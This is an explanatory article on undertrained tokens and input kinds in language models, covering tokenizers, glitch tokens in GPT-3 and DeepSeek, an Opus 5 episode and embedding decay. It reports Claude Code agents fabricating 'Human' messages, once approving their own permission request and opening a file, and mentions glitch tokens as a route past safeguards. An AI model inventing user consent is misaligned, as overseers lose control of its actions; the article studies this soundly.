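# Undertrained Regions of Language Models and the Behaviour They Produce

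## How parts of a model come to be barely trained

A large language model is a program that continues text using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the program predicts the next piece of a text, and a procedure compares the prediction with the actual next piece and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Some parts of a model are used billions of times during training, and others hardly ever. An *undertrained region* is a token (a unit of text), an internal feature or a kind of input that a stage of training reached rarely or never.

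A model's behaviour in a barely trained region is hard to predict. Often it makes a plain error, such as misspelling a word that the user asked it to copy. AI safety researchers worry that the model may also lose habits its developers tried to instil, such as refusing to help build a weapon, and that the usual tests may not catch this. Plain errors are easy to find, but finding them does not show whether the model has kept those habits.

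### Text, tokens and byte-pair encoding

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or fragments of words. The model handles each token as one item, not as a series of letters. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model and then leave it fixed. Most developers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a method of data compression.

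BPE builds its vocabulary, the list of all tokens, by repeatedly merging the most common pair of adjacent tokens in a training text. If the text is "low low lower lowest", every letter starts as a token. The pairs l+o and o+w each occur four times, more than any other, so BPE picks one of them. If it picks l+o, it adds the token "lo" to the vocabulary and replaces every l+o in the text with it. The most common pair is then lo+w, so BPE adds "low". Next it merges low+e, which occurs twice, and adds "lowe". To split a new string, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. If BPE stops after these three merges, "slowest" becomes s, lowe, s, t.

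Most real tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes, the small units in which computers store text, so that they can encode any string. Building them also takes far more steps. The tokenizer of Qwen3.8, a recent model from Alibaba, has 248,077 tokens in use.

Even the toy example contains a token that would never appear in a model's training input. After the three merges, the training text is tokenized as low, low, lowe+r and lowe+s+t, so "lo" no longer appears in it. BPE used "lo" only to build "low", but the token stays in the vocabulary.

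### Input and output embeddings

A token's *input embedding* is the list of numbers that represents it when the model reads it. Its *output embedding* is the list the model uses to score it as a candidate for the next token to write. If *h* is the model's final internal state and *u* is a token's output embedding, the token's score is the dot product *h · u*. The model then turns the scores of all the tokens in its vocabulary into probabilities.

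Some models use a single table of numbers both to represent input tokens and to score possible output tokens, a practice known as weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Pythia family, which uses two tables, the embeddings make up over 73% of all weights in the smallest model and about 9% in a version with 2.8 billion weights. Tying therefore saves a larger share of space in small models. In the Qwen3 family, models up to 4 billion weights share one table, and those from 8 billion upwards have two. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the models that tie and DeepSeek-V3 among those that do not.

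The difference matters for rare tokens. When the input and output embeddings are in separate tables, a token's input embedding gets a learning signal only when the token appears in the training text. But every training step adjusts the output embeddings of the whole vocabulary, if only to lower the scores of tokens that did not come next.

### Pretraining and post-training

The first of two main training stages is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a *base model*, which continues text and does not act as an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as text to complete. If it is given a request for a recipe, it may well continue with more requests for recipes.

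*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant and teaches it to behave safely. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example conversations. They then train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and often finish with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model with 16 billion weights that was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then post-trained on about 2.9 million fine-tuning examples, 150,000 preference pairs and 29,800 prompts for reinforcement learning. The team discarded every fine-tuning conversation longer than 32,768 tokens, so one pass through the fine-tuning set is at most 95 billion tokens, or 1.3% of pretraining, and almost certainly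 much less. A set that small can leave out many kinds of input that pretraining covered.

The stages are not fully separate. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe an intermediate stage of 100 billion tokens. They mixed instructions and worked reasoning into it to prepare the base model for the training that followed.

### Why vocabularies contain tokens the model hardly saw

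The most important cause is a mismatch of texts. Developers build the tokenizer on one body of text and train the model on another, and a string that was common in the first may be almost absent from the second. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, surveyed a wide range of models for undertrained tokens. In each model they picked out the 2% or so of tokens whose embeddings looked least trained, prompted the model to repeat them, and counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of even 1%. Their results include several models that share a tokenizer but not a training text:

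| Tokenizer | Model | Model's training text, compared with the tokenizer's | Undertrained tokens confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | close | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | further removed | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J 6B | further removed | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | the same | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | the same | 14 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | different | 178 of 993 |

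These models also differ in size and training recipe, so the comparison is not controlled. Still, the pattern holds for both tokenizers, and the contrast between Pythia and OLMo is hard to explain otherwise. One of the tokens confirmed in GPT-J but not in GPT-2 is "SolidGoldMagikarp", the example that first made the problem known.

Developers still borrow tokenizers for sensible reasons. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports small benchmark gains after a switch to the vocabulary OpenAI built for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Instella-MoE, which Liu and colleagues trained from scratch on open collections of text, uses the tokenizer of DeepSeek-V3. In Land and Bartolo's survey, models with borrowed tokenizers had the highest counts of undertrained tokens.

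Training the tokenizer and the model on the same kind of text does not remove the problem, because a tokenizer can overfit. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) built a tokenizer for program code on a random 0.25% of the files on which they then trained a small model. Of the 646 most suspicious tokens, 640 were undertrained, and since nearly every token they tested failed, the true number may be higher. In a sample of 36,052 files, one repetitive project can use its private names often enough for them to become tokens. Several tokens came from a single project called FHIR. StarCoder2, a published code model, has a token made of misspelled "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text, which Land and Bartolo traced to one document about long variable names.

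Chizhov and colleagues propose to reduce undertrained tokens by changing how BPE chooses which pairs to merge. Ordinary BPE merges the pair with the highest frequency *F*. Their best version ranks pairs by *F* · log *R* · *L*, where *R* is the number of projects that contain the pair and *L* is the number of programming languages. A pair found in only one project scores zero, because log 1 is zero. With this rule, the number of undertrained tokens fell from 640 to 44.

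The tokens that remained were mostly pieces such as "OOLEAN" and "trieve", left over from "BOOLEAN" and "retrieve", like "lo" in the toy example. *Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) measures them by *final exposure*, the number of times a token still appears in the text after all merges have run. The token "vironment", for example, is frequent early on, until a later merge absorbs it into "environment". In vocabularies of 8,000 to 18,000 tokens, roughly 1 to 3% of the learned tokens fell below Shao's thresholds, meaning they were rare but not necessarily absent.

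Developers also cannot simply delete such fragments, because the tokenizer may use them to build whole words. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the merge rule for "rastructure" from Qwen3.8's tokenizer. The tokenizer then split "infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model began to fail on a word it had handled well.

A few tokens are untrained by design. Of the 256 byte values, 13 cannot occur in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examined four current models and found the embeddings of exactly these 13 bytes still at their starting size. By contrast, it estimates that the newline byte appears about a trillion times when a model is trained on 36 trillion tokens.

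### Undertrained, unreachable and glitch tokens

An *undertrained token* is one that appeared rarely or never in the model's training text. Land and Bartolo call a token "untrained" only when there is clear evidence that it never appeared. In their survey, severely undertrained tokens typically make up 0.1 to 1% of a vocabulary.

An *unreachable token* is one that the tokenizer never produces from any text. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, give a formal test: run the tokenizer on the token's own string, and if the result is anything other than that single token, merging cannot produce it. Suppose a tokenizer splits "information" into inform+ation, and someone later adds "infor" and "mation" to the vocabulary. The old merges run first and the new tokens never appear. Across four tokenizers and 70 languages, the customary way of extending a vocabulary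 left between 3.6% and 10.5% of the added tokens unreachable by merges, on average. (Some tokenizers have a shortcut that emits a token whenever a whole word matches it, and for those the test overstates the problem.)

Unreachable tokens are usually, but not always, untrained. Land and Bartolo found more than 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks in OLMo's tokenizer, many of which the model had apparently seen in training. A change in the tokenizer software partly explains this.

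A *glitch token* is a token that makes a model fail or behave oddly, whatever the cause, so the number found depends on how the model is tested. Tang and colleagues ask the model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and they label it a glitch token if the model fails at any of these tasks. By that standard, 22,026 tokens of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct are glitch tokens, or 17% of its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 undertrained tokens in the closely related Llama 3 8B. They used a much stricter criterion and tested only 2,540 candidates, but the fortyfold gap suggests that Tang and colleagues' test catches many tokens that are not severely undertrained.

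### Tokens, features and kinds of input

Undertraining is easiest to find in tokens, because anyone with the model's files can go through the list of them. It can also affect a *feature*, a direction in the model's internal activity that tends to stand for one recognisable thing. There is no such list of features, so researchers must first extract them, often with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into many features with few active at once. If the training text rarely activated a feature, training had few chances to correct what the model does with it.

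A whole kind of input, such as a language, a file format or a style of conversation, can also be undertrained, even when most of its tokens are well trained. Byte counts by Zhang and colleagues illustrate this. When a character has no token of its own, the tokenizer spells it out in bytes. With Qwen3.8's tokenizer, these bytes make up 0.003% of the tokens in Russian web text and 45% in Amharic. The bytes themselves are well trained because they also encode rare Chinese characters, emoji and much else; the typical one occurs some 700 million times in 36 trillion tokens. An Amharic sentence can therefore consist largely of familiar tokens in an order that was presumably much rarer in training. Conversely, an otherwise ordinary English request can contain a single undertrained token.

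### Ignorance and missing safety training

The effects of thin training depend on the stage at which it occurs. In a *pretraining gap*, the model lacks knowledge or skill. Llama 3's vocabulary includes the token "krvldkf", and a model that has rarely seen this string in training can do little with it, useful or harmful. In a *post-training gap*, the model is capable because pretraining covered the region well, but the later training that makes it a safe assistant barely covered that region. For example, a data format might fill millions of pages of public code but appear in none of the conversations used to train the model to refuse. The model can read the format easily, but whether it refuses a harmful request written in it depends on how well its refusal training generalises.

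Only the post-training gap clearly threatens alignment, the match between what a model does and what its developers intend. A model can give dangerous help only if it understands the request and can answer it well. A pretraining gap tends to remove both abilities, so the model typically produces nonsense. With a post-training gap, the model keeps both abilities but may no longer refuse.

The argument assumes that capability comes mainly from pretraining. The best support for this is work on the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that models acquire nearly all their knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly makes it accessible. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable by using the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when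 it can use the model's weights. They searched for short programs in mathematics, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, adding 151 kilobytes of information was enough for strong performance. Base models could also reach high scores, but sometimes only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut the required length by several orders of magnitude.

A capability can be present before post-training and still be hard to elicit, so in a post-training gap a model's behaviour may be unshaped and the model may also use its capabilities poorly. The study did not measure safety. Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance on many tasks keeps rising with much further training, so post-training probably adds some new skill.

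Attacks that use undertrained tokens would complicate this division. Land and Bartolo mention that such a token could push a model outside the conditions it was trained for and so help an attacker get past its safeguards. The token would be a pretraining gap, but the model could understand the harmful request around it. A failure of reliability can also do damage without any failure of alignment, for instance when a program acts on a garbled answer.

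A standard safety evaluation sends a model a fixed set of harmful requests, and human or automated judges label each answer safe or unsafe. The share of unsafe answers is the model's *unsafe rate*. This rate covers only the kinds of request in the set, so it does not reflect gaps in post-training on other kinds.

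## Reports of strange behaviour in deployed models

Much of what researchers know about undertrained regions began with someone reporting an odd reply from a deployed model. Three such episodes stand out. The 2023 and 2025 episodes involved single tokens, and the models mostly made plain errors. The 2026 episode involved a whole kind of message. It bears more directly on safety because the model stayed fluent but stopped acting as an assistant.

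### Tokens that GPT-3 could not repeat

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, describe a discovery they made by accident while building a tool that finds the prompt most likely to make a model produce a chosen word. The tool relies on the tendency of tokens with related meanings to have similar embeddings. To explore this, they sorted the embeddings of GPT's tokens into clusters and looked up the token nearest the centre of each. They expected each token to fit its cluster's theme, but the same few strings kept turning up whatever the theme, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" (the leading spaces are part of the tokens). Many of these strings lay close to the average of all 50,257 token embeddings.

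Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins couldn't find an explanation for the strings through web searches, so they asked ChatGPT about them. It treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". But ChatGPT had no adjustable settings and OpenAI kept changing it, so they moved to davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. They asked it to repeat a string, using twelve slightly different wordings of the request.

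Repeating a token is trivial for most tokens. When asked to repeat the odd ones, the model often gave evasive replies such as "I can't hear you." Sometimes it gave a different word, such as "dog" for " DevOnline" and "idiosyncrasy" for " guiIcon". It also spelled strings out incorrectly, giving "S-I-N-G-U-R-I-D" for "SpaceEngineers". A few replies were rude, such as "You're a jerk" in response to a polite request to repeat "StreamerBot".

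The replies also varied when they should not have. Rumbelow and Watkins had set the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, to 0. At that setting a model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Yet " guiActiveUn" led to "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the token left several continuations nearly tied. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can differ slightly between runs. These differences normally don't affect the output, but in a near tie they can change which token is picked, and every later token depends on that choice.

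They next tested every token in the vocabulary with the same kind of request. Simple text matching ruled out all but a few thousand. They asked ChatGPT to repeat these in lists of 50, which left 374. About 241 of those caused only minor errors. ChatGPT turned "ysics" into "physics" and "bsite" into "website", for example, because such fragments hardly ever stand alone. The remaining 133 or so, roughly one token in 380, made ChatGPT stall or make something up, or made the GPT-3 model produce insulting or bizarre text. They stressed that the weirdness varied in degree and that their list was a starting point. They later added two tokens that the sweep had missed.

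On 14 February 2023 they noted that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. The strange replies continued in OpenAI's developer playground, especially with the instruct model, so whatever OpenAI changed did not reach every affected model.

It is unclear whether these replies count as unsafe behaviour. OpenAI had trained the instruct model to be useful, so insulting a polite user is a failure of that training as well as an error. But Rumbelow and Watkins only asked the model to repeat strings and did not combine a glitch token with a harmful request, so their results cannot show whether such a token weakens a model's refusals. Many of the replies also look like scraps of other documents, including an emergency broadcast notice, a web page's "not authorized" message and a line of dialogue from a story. The model may have failed to identify what it had to repeat and reverted to continuing text,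 as a base model does. If so, the insults are not evidence of hostility.

### Where the strings came from

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected from the start that the tokenizer's builders had used text from shop websites, Reddit threads and game logs, and that OpenAI had left much of this text out of the models' training data. Later searches by them and their readers traced most of the strings to such sources.

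SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, Adinida, Smartstocks and davidjl123 are users of r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members take turns posting the next whole number. A chart of the forum's most prolific counters listed their names. The last of them appears in the vocabulary as " davidjl". "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", "quickShip" and "isSpecialOrderable" match code from an online shop's page for a dress. Ten tokens came from the space-flight game Kerbal Space Program, and a larger group came from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Three of these Puzzle & Dragons tokens are pieces of the Japanese for "thirty-one", probably because the game once ran a promotion with the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins. Nobody found a source for "?????-?????-", the token that had prompted the crudest insult.

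Some tokens are rare because they are leftovers of merging, like "lo" in the toy example, rather than because of a mismatch of texts. BPE numbers its tokens in the order it creates them, and "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" are numbers 40240, 40241 and 40242. This suggests that the two shorter strings almost never occurred outside the longest one, so they would be rare in training even if OpenAI had kept the shop pages. The token " practition" is a similar leftover, from "practitioner". It appears only 13 times in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training text, mostly in misspellings.

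"Undertrained" describes these tokens better than "untrained", because at least some of them received some training. Replies to " petertodd" often mention Bitcoin, and Peter Todd is a Bitcoin developer, so the model had evidently learned something about the name. ChatGPT also gave numbers for two of the counters, "182" for " TheNitromeFan" and, for a while, "406" for " Smartstocks". That could be chance, but it is what one would expect if the model had seen the names a few times beside numbers.

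### New tokens in DeepSeek's models

Two years later, the same kind of failure appeared in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Simon Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, drew attention to a search for glitch tokens in V3, a general chat model, and R1, a version trained to reason at length before it answers. The basic test was again repetition. The model had a standing instruction to repeat the requested string and nothing else, and the user's message supplied one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000.

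One of the tokens that failed was " Nameeee", which the model interpreted as an emoji in some runs and as a mathematical expression in others. Neither misreading was hostile or dangerous.

The finding matters mainly because it dates from January 2025, when glitch tokens were already well known and a developer could look for them with a one-line prompt. They persisted anyway, probably because developers have little reason to care about a string that almost no user types. They can also spread when a developer reuses another model's tokenizer. Instella-MoE uses DeepSeek-V3's, so its vocabulary also includes " Nameeee".

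### Claude Opus 5 and unfinished messages

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Opus 5*). Within three days, users on the social network X were posting strange replies it had given to messages that announced further text and then stopped. Opus 5 often responded sensibly by pointing out that the text was missing. At other times it wrote the missing text itself, as a base model would, producing stories, technical documents, transcripts and messages in the voice of an imaginary user.

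Users soon gave different accounts of how easily this happened. In the LessWrong discussion *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), one user produced the effect about 70% of the time with the model's reasoning set to low or medium. Another failed more than 30 times on Anthropic's website, then succeeded through Anthropic's interface for software developers. A third compared accounts with the same type of subscription and concluded that some could not produce the effect at all, perhaps because Anthropic's servers handled those accounts differently.

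The most systematic tests came from a hobbyist. The blog Austin's Nerdy Things, in *I sent Claude Opus 5* (2026), recorded 649 calls to the model through Amazon's cloud service and 720 through Anthropic's own interface. The blogger had Claude run the tests and draft the analysis, then had a model from OpenAI attack the findings, two of which did not survive. Identical messages produced replies of anywhere between 17 and 4,867 tokens. What mattered most was the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation:

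| System prompt | Runs in which Opus 5 wrote a document |
|---|---|
| None | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| A single sentence calling the model a helpful assistant, reasoning off | 9 of 12 |
| The same sentence, reasoning on | 1 of 12 |
| A statement that the model is chatting with a user through a messaging interface | 0 of 24 |

These results would explain some of the failed replications, because Anthropic's website adds its own system prompt, whereas a developer can send a message without one. They cannot explain every failure, since other people did get the effect on the website.

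One of those people was Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student in social psychology who studies how chatbots reinforce delusions. For *What Claude Saw Below*, Nicholls (2026) collected several hundred of the outputs over a few days. From 2 August the trick no longer worked reliably on Opus 5, though its predecessor, Opus 4.8, still responded better. Nicholls took this as a possible sign of a patch, but Anthropic had not commented publicly. If it did make a change, judging by the table, a new system prompt might have been enough. In that case, the underlying model would behave as before whenever a developer left the prompt out.

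Users also disagreed about what the outputs tended to contain. Austin's Nerdy Things found that mapmakers were a common subject, with nine of 27 titled pieces involving maps. On LessWrong, people mostly posted darker material, such as imaginary users in a manic state, flattery, and attempts to talk an AI out of its rules. One poster inferred that the model was drawing on a safety-oriented stage of its post-training. Another replied that people are more likely to post a disturbing output than a recipe, but agreed that safety themes seemed more common than they should be.

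In Nicholls's collection, psychosis involving AI was the largest theme and machine consciousness the second. But Claude had access to stored notes on Nicholls's work, which concerns these subjects, and Nicholls often added opening words that invited a confession. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues in the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* that no such framing is neutral, because each steers the model towards a certain kind of text. A reader of the newsletter proposed a controlled test, with neutral, humble and distressed framings in random order and judges who do not know which is which, but nobody seems to have run it.

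### Thin training, mistaken turns or leaked text

The explanation most relevant to undertrained regions is that post-training had rarely covered messages of this form. Opus 5 wrote fluent, well-organised documents, so it did not lack knowledge or skill. But it did not treat the input as something a user had said, which is the kind of failure a gap in post-training should produce.

Two of the blog's results fit this account. When Austin's Nerdy Things sent an ordinary sentence that broke off mid-word, the model noted in all 12 runs that the message seemed to be cut off. People often send half-finished sentences, so post-training probably covers them. When a similar break came in what looked like the opening of a document, the model continued the document. The effect of the system prompt also fits, since a line about a user and a messaging interface makes the input more like the conversations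 developers use to train assistants.

This explanation is hard to check because nobody outside Anthropic can count how often such messages appeared in training. It also has to explain why the problem appeared in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but, by most reports, not in earlier models, whose training presumably had the same gap. The outputs also contain much that the models must have learned in post-training. Nicholls found Claude's favourite expressions even in text that was supposed to come from a user, along with familiar kinds of jailbreak (attempts to get a model past its safeguards). Perhaps training had covered such conversations heavily and the model was reproducing the user's side instead of its own, which would be nearly the opposite of an undertrained region.

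Another explanation is that the model loses track of whose turn it is. A chat model receives the whole conversation as one long text, with special markers showing where each speaker begins and ends. If the model loses track of these markers, it may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The blog has good evidence that this happened. Some replies began mid-word. To test whether they were pieces of the hidden formatting that surrounds every message, as the blogger first suspected, the blogger ended a message on a word that could also be the beginning of longer words. The replies completed it in several different ways. Fixed formatting could not have matched the user's last letters, so in those runs the model was continuing the user's text.

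Opus 5 also made the opposite mistake, treating its own text as the user's. In one run that Austin's Nerdy Things recorded, it made up a message from someone baking mooncakes for a grandmother, broke off, and then replied with baking advice as if a user had sent the message. When people asked the model why it had written one of its strange texts, it tended to reply that they had written it. These replies are weaker evidence, because a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable.

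Similar mix-ups occurred months earlier, without any unfinished message. Young (2026) reported in *Edward James Young's Shortform* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes wrote itself a message labelled "Human" and then acted on it. This happened with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 while the agent was monitoring training runs unattended, and some of the messages changed how it monitored them. Another user described a case in which the agent asked for permission to save its work and change a settings file, answered "yes" on the user's behalf, and had opened a file when the user stopped it.

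These cases may matter more for safety than anything Opus 5 wrote about mapmakers. One commenter pointed out that an agent able to invent its user's consent can do something forbidden and still appear obedient. The invented instructions in the recorded examples were harmless, and nothing indicates that the model produced them to get its way.

There is strong evidence that the model lost track of whose turn it was, and thin training on these kinds of inputs is one possible reason. The evidence for that cause is indirect, and the Claude Code cases weaken it a little because they suggest that recent Claude models mix up speakers on more ordinary inputs too.

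Many users worried that they were reading other people's private conversations. Nicholls could not disprove this but called it "vanishingly unlikely", for three reasons. The supposed user messages were full of Claude's mannerisms. Many contained details of Nicholls's life, which were very unlikely to have come from a stranger's chat. And a model trained on many user messages in post-training can write new ones in the same style without any leak.

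Together, these arguments count strongly against a leak of live conversations, but less strongly against the possibility that some passages repeat training text word for word. Researchers had shown years earlier that a chatbot told to repeat one word endlessly would sometimes start copying its pretraining data. Some readers on LessWrong thought the Opus 5 texts sounded more human than Claude usually does. A search for exact matches might show whether the passages were copied, but none of the reports describes one.

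### A hidden character?

Some of the outputs were distressing. Claude, speaking as itself, said that it was conscious, that Anthropic was a fraud, or that it was frightened all the time. Some readers thought this was the real Claude, free of its training.

Nicholls disagrees, chiefly because the outputs contradict each other. Given the same opening words, the model insisted once that it was conscious and another time that it had no interior at all. A hidden character with settled views would presumably repeat them. Nicholls saw a model "moving through possibilities" that are normally hidden behind its usual persona. Several of the worst passages ended by switching to an imaginary user, who explained that the text came from a novel. The contradictions don't rule out a stable tendency, since the model could still make some claims more often than others. Mowshowitz quotes an observer who found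 that Opus 5 produced complaints about its treatment far more readily than other Claude models in the same state. If that is right, something in its training differed, though this need not mean that it has a hidden character.

Opinions also differ on whether the model's safety training still worked. Austin's Nerdy Things argued that it did, but on the thin evidence of two examples. The model had written, unprompted, a dialogue against stripping AI systems of their constraints, and it had declined to play a sinister alter ego. Nicholls noticed that Claude never complied with dangerous requests when it appeared as itself in these texts, but would not call the safeguards intact because the model also produced a graphic account of an overdose and tirades against Anthropic. A commenter on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* claimed, without giving an example, that the trick could get the model past its guardrails.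 Nobody measured how often the model responded unsafely to messages of this form.

Part of the protection came from outside the model. Anthropic's interface can cut off a reply and withhold the text, and it did so in 10.7% of the 720 direct calls, nearly always when the message was an unfinished document. It often did this by mistake. The title of an imaginary maintenance log that mentioned a cartographer triggered the cutoff in all 12 runs, but never did when the log's number was removed.

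Anthropic's published test results showed no sign of the episode, and Mowshowitz criticised the company for missing it. Anthropic (2026) reported in its documentation for Opus 5 that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in evaluations of harmful use, user wellbeing and child safety. Both models seem to share the problem, in which case comparing them could not have exposed it.

### Glitch tokens as a warning for alignment

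Some alignment researchers take these reports seriously because many of the field's central worries concern how a model behaves on inputs unlike those in its training. The best-known example is the mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues its own goal, which matched the intended goal only in the situations training covered. Sceptics tend to dismiss such ideas as science fiction, though the claim that a Reddit user's name could make a leading language model insult people would have sounded like science fiction in 2022 too.

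Nobody is known to have predicted the behaviour before Rumbelow and Watkins published, although the facts behind it were available to anyone who worked on these models. The explanation seemed obvious afterwards. Other surprises may be equally hard to predict, even if they are also easy to explain once someone has found them.

Glitch tokens also make it harder to think of a model as a person. Someone who sees an unfamiliar written symbol does not start shouting about bananas. The comparison is imperfect because a person can break a symbol down into lines and curves, whereas a model receives a token whole, but this difference is another reason not to expect human reactions.

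This is convincing evidence of unpredictability but much weaker evidence of danger. People fear a competent system that pursues the wrong goal, whereas GPT-3 with a glitch token was not competent at anything and pursued no goal that anyone could identify. The inputs were also rare, and OpenAI dealt with them in ChatGPT within weeks. The Opus 5 episode is closer to what people fear because the model kept its abilities, but Nicholls found no consistent aim behind the outputs. The agent that answered its own request for permission is a better warning than either, since it took real steps based on an instruction that no one had given.

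### What case reports can establish

A single well-recorded case is enough to show that a behaviour exists. The evidence in the 2023 report is especially secure because GPT-2 and GPT-J are public, so anyone can still inspect the embeddings that led to the discovery. The Opus 5 reports depend more on records made at the time, because Anthropic can change the service and nobody outside the company has a copy of the model. Austin's Nerdy Things published every raw response.

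Case reports cannot show how common a behaviour is. The 70% figure applies to one user who deliberately sent the trigger, and the rate in ordinary use must be far lower, because people seldom say they are including a text and then forget to include it. Collections of screenshots are an even worse guide, since people share the replies that startled them.

These reports are also poor evidence of what causes the behaviour. Thin training is very likely the cause for the GPT-3 tokens, because their origins have been traced and their embeddings are odd. There is no comparable evidence for Opus 5, and thin training is one of several plausible explanations. To decide between them, someone with access would have to count how many messages like those reported are in the training data, or add more and see whether the behaviour goes away.

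## What training does to rarely used tokens, and how the weights show it

Developers seldom publish a model's training text, but many publish its weights. Training affects the embeddings of tokens that occur in the text differently from those of tokens that don't, and fairly simple mathematics predicts both effects. Anyone with the weights can therefore list the tokens that were probably missing from the training text without prompting the model.

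### Unseen input embeddings shrink

Training adjusts each weight according to its *gradient*, which measures how the model's prediction error would change if that weight changed slightly. If a token never occurs in the training text, the model never uses its input embedding to make a prediction, so the embedding's gradient is exactly zero and prediction errors never change it.

In many training runs, one other thing does. *Weight decay* multiplies each weight by a number slightly below one at every step, which stops weights from growing too large. In AdamW, a standard training procedure for language models, that number is 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (roughly, the size of each step) and λ is the strength of the decay. An unseen token's embedding keeps pointing in its random starting direction, but after *T* steps its length is

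starting length × (1 − ηλ)ᵀ

Suppose η = 0.0001, λ = 0.1 and *T* = 200,000. Then ηλ = 0.00001, so each step shrinks the embedding by one part in 100,000. After 200,000 steps, about e⁻², or 14%, of its starting length remains. The embeddings of common tokens decay too, but their gradients keep rebuilding them.

Longer training runs shrink unseen embeddings much further. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked the formula against OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with open training data and published settings. Its learning rate varied during training, so the formula needs a separate factor for each step. Over about 1.22 million steps, ηλ sums to 26 or 27, which should shrink an unseen embedding to a few trillionths of its starting length. In the released model, 251 input embeddings are shorter than one millionth, and 250 of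 those are between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths long.

None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text, whereas every token in the sample had an embedding at least 0.11 long. The sample is a tiny part of the 5.13 trillion tokens used in training, so the 251 may have appeared in the rest. But 250 embeddings would be unlikely to end up so close to the same length if gradients had moved them.

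Liu and colleagues also ran a controlled test with four small models whose vocabulary included 500 tokens that never appeared in the training text. With separate input and output tables and ordinary weight decay, all 500 input embeddings shrank by the amount the formula predicts, matching it to five significant digits. When they tied the tables or turned off decay for the embeddings, all 500 kept a normal length.

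The same contrast appears in published models. Liu and colleagues examined 291 models for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input embeddings have a norm below one millionth. They found such tokens in 67 of the 190 models with separate input and output embedding tables, and in none of the 101 models with tied tables.

Some of the remaining 123 models with separate tables have no near-zero embeddings because of how their developers applied weight decay. The OLMo 2 team exempted embeddings from it. Land and Bartolo report that in GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay affects only the weights used in a training step, so an unseen token's embedding stays low but does not approach zero. A near-zero embedding also requires that the token almost never appeared in training. DeepSeek-V3 has no near-zero embeddings, yet it could not repeat " Nameeee".

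### How a missed token can disrupt later training

Near-zero embeddings seldom matter during ordinary use of a model, but they can matter a great deal during further training. Most current models rescale a token's internal state to a standard size before each layer. When that state is near zero, rescaling can magnify gradients up to a thousandfold.

In a transformer, the design behind most language models, the first layer usually ends the problem by mixing in information from earlier tokens, which returns the state to a normal size. Some newer designs, such as Mamba, use the current token to control how much of that earlier information gets through, and a near-zero token lets through almost nothing. The state therefore stays tiny for several layers, and their magnifications multiply to more than 10³⁰ in some models.

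Standard training software fails without warning when a gradient exceeds about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. To keep updates from growing too large, the software divides the gradients by a total computed from their squares. The square of such a large gradient doesn't fit in a 32-bit number, so the software records the total as infinite. Dividing by infinity sets every gradient to zero, and the model learns nothing from that batch of text.

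Liu and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text. Only 62 of the model's 131,072 tokens had near-zero embeddings, but these tokens wiped out the new learning in 19.8% of training steps. The final model was only slightly worse, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 13.44, compared with 13.04 when the team limited the embedding gradients separately.

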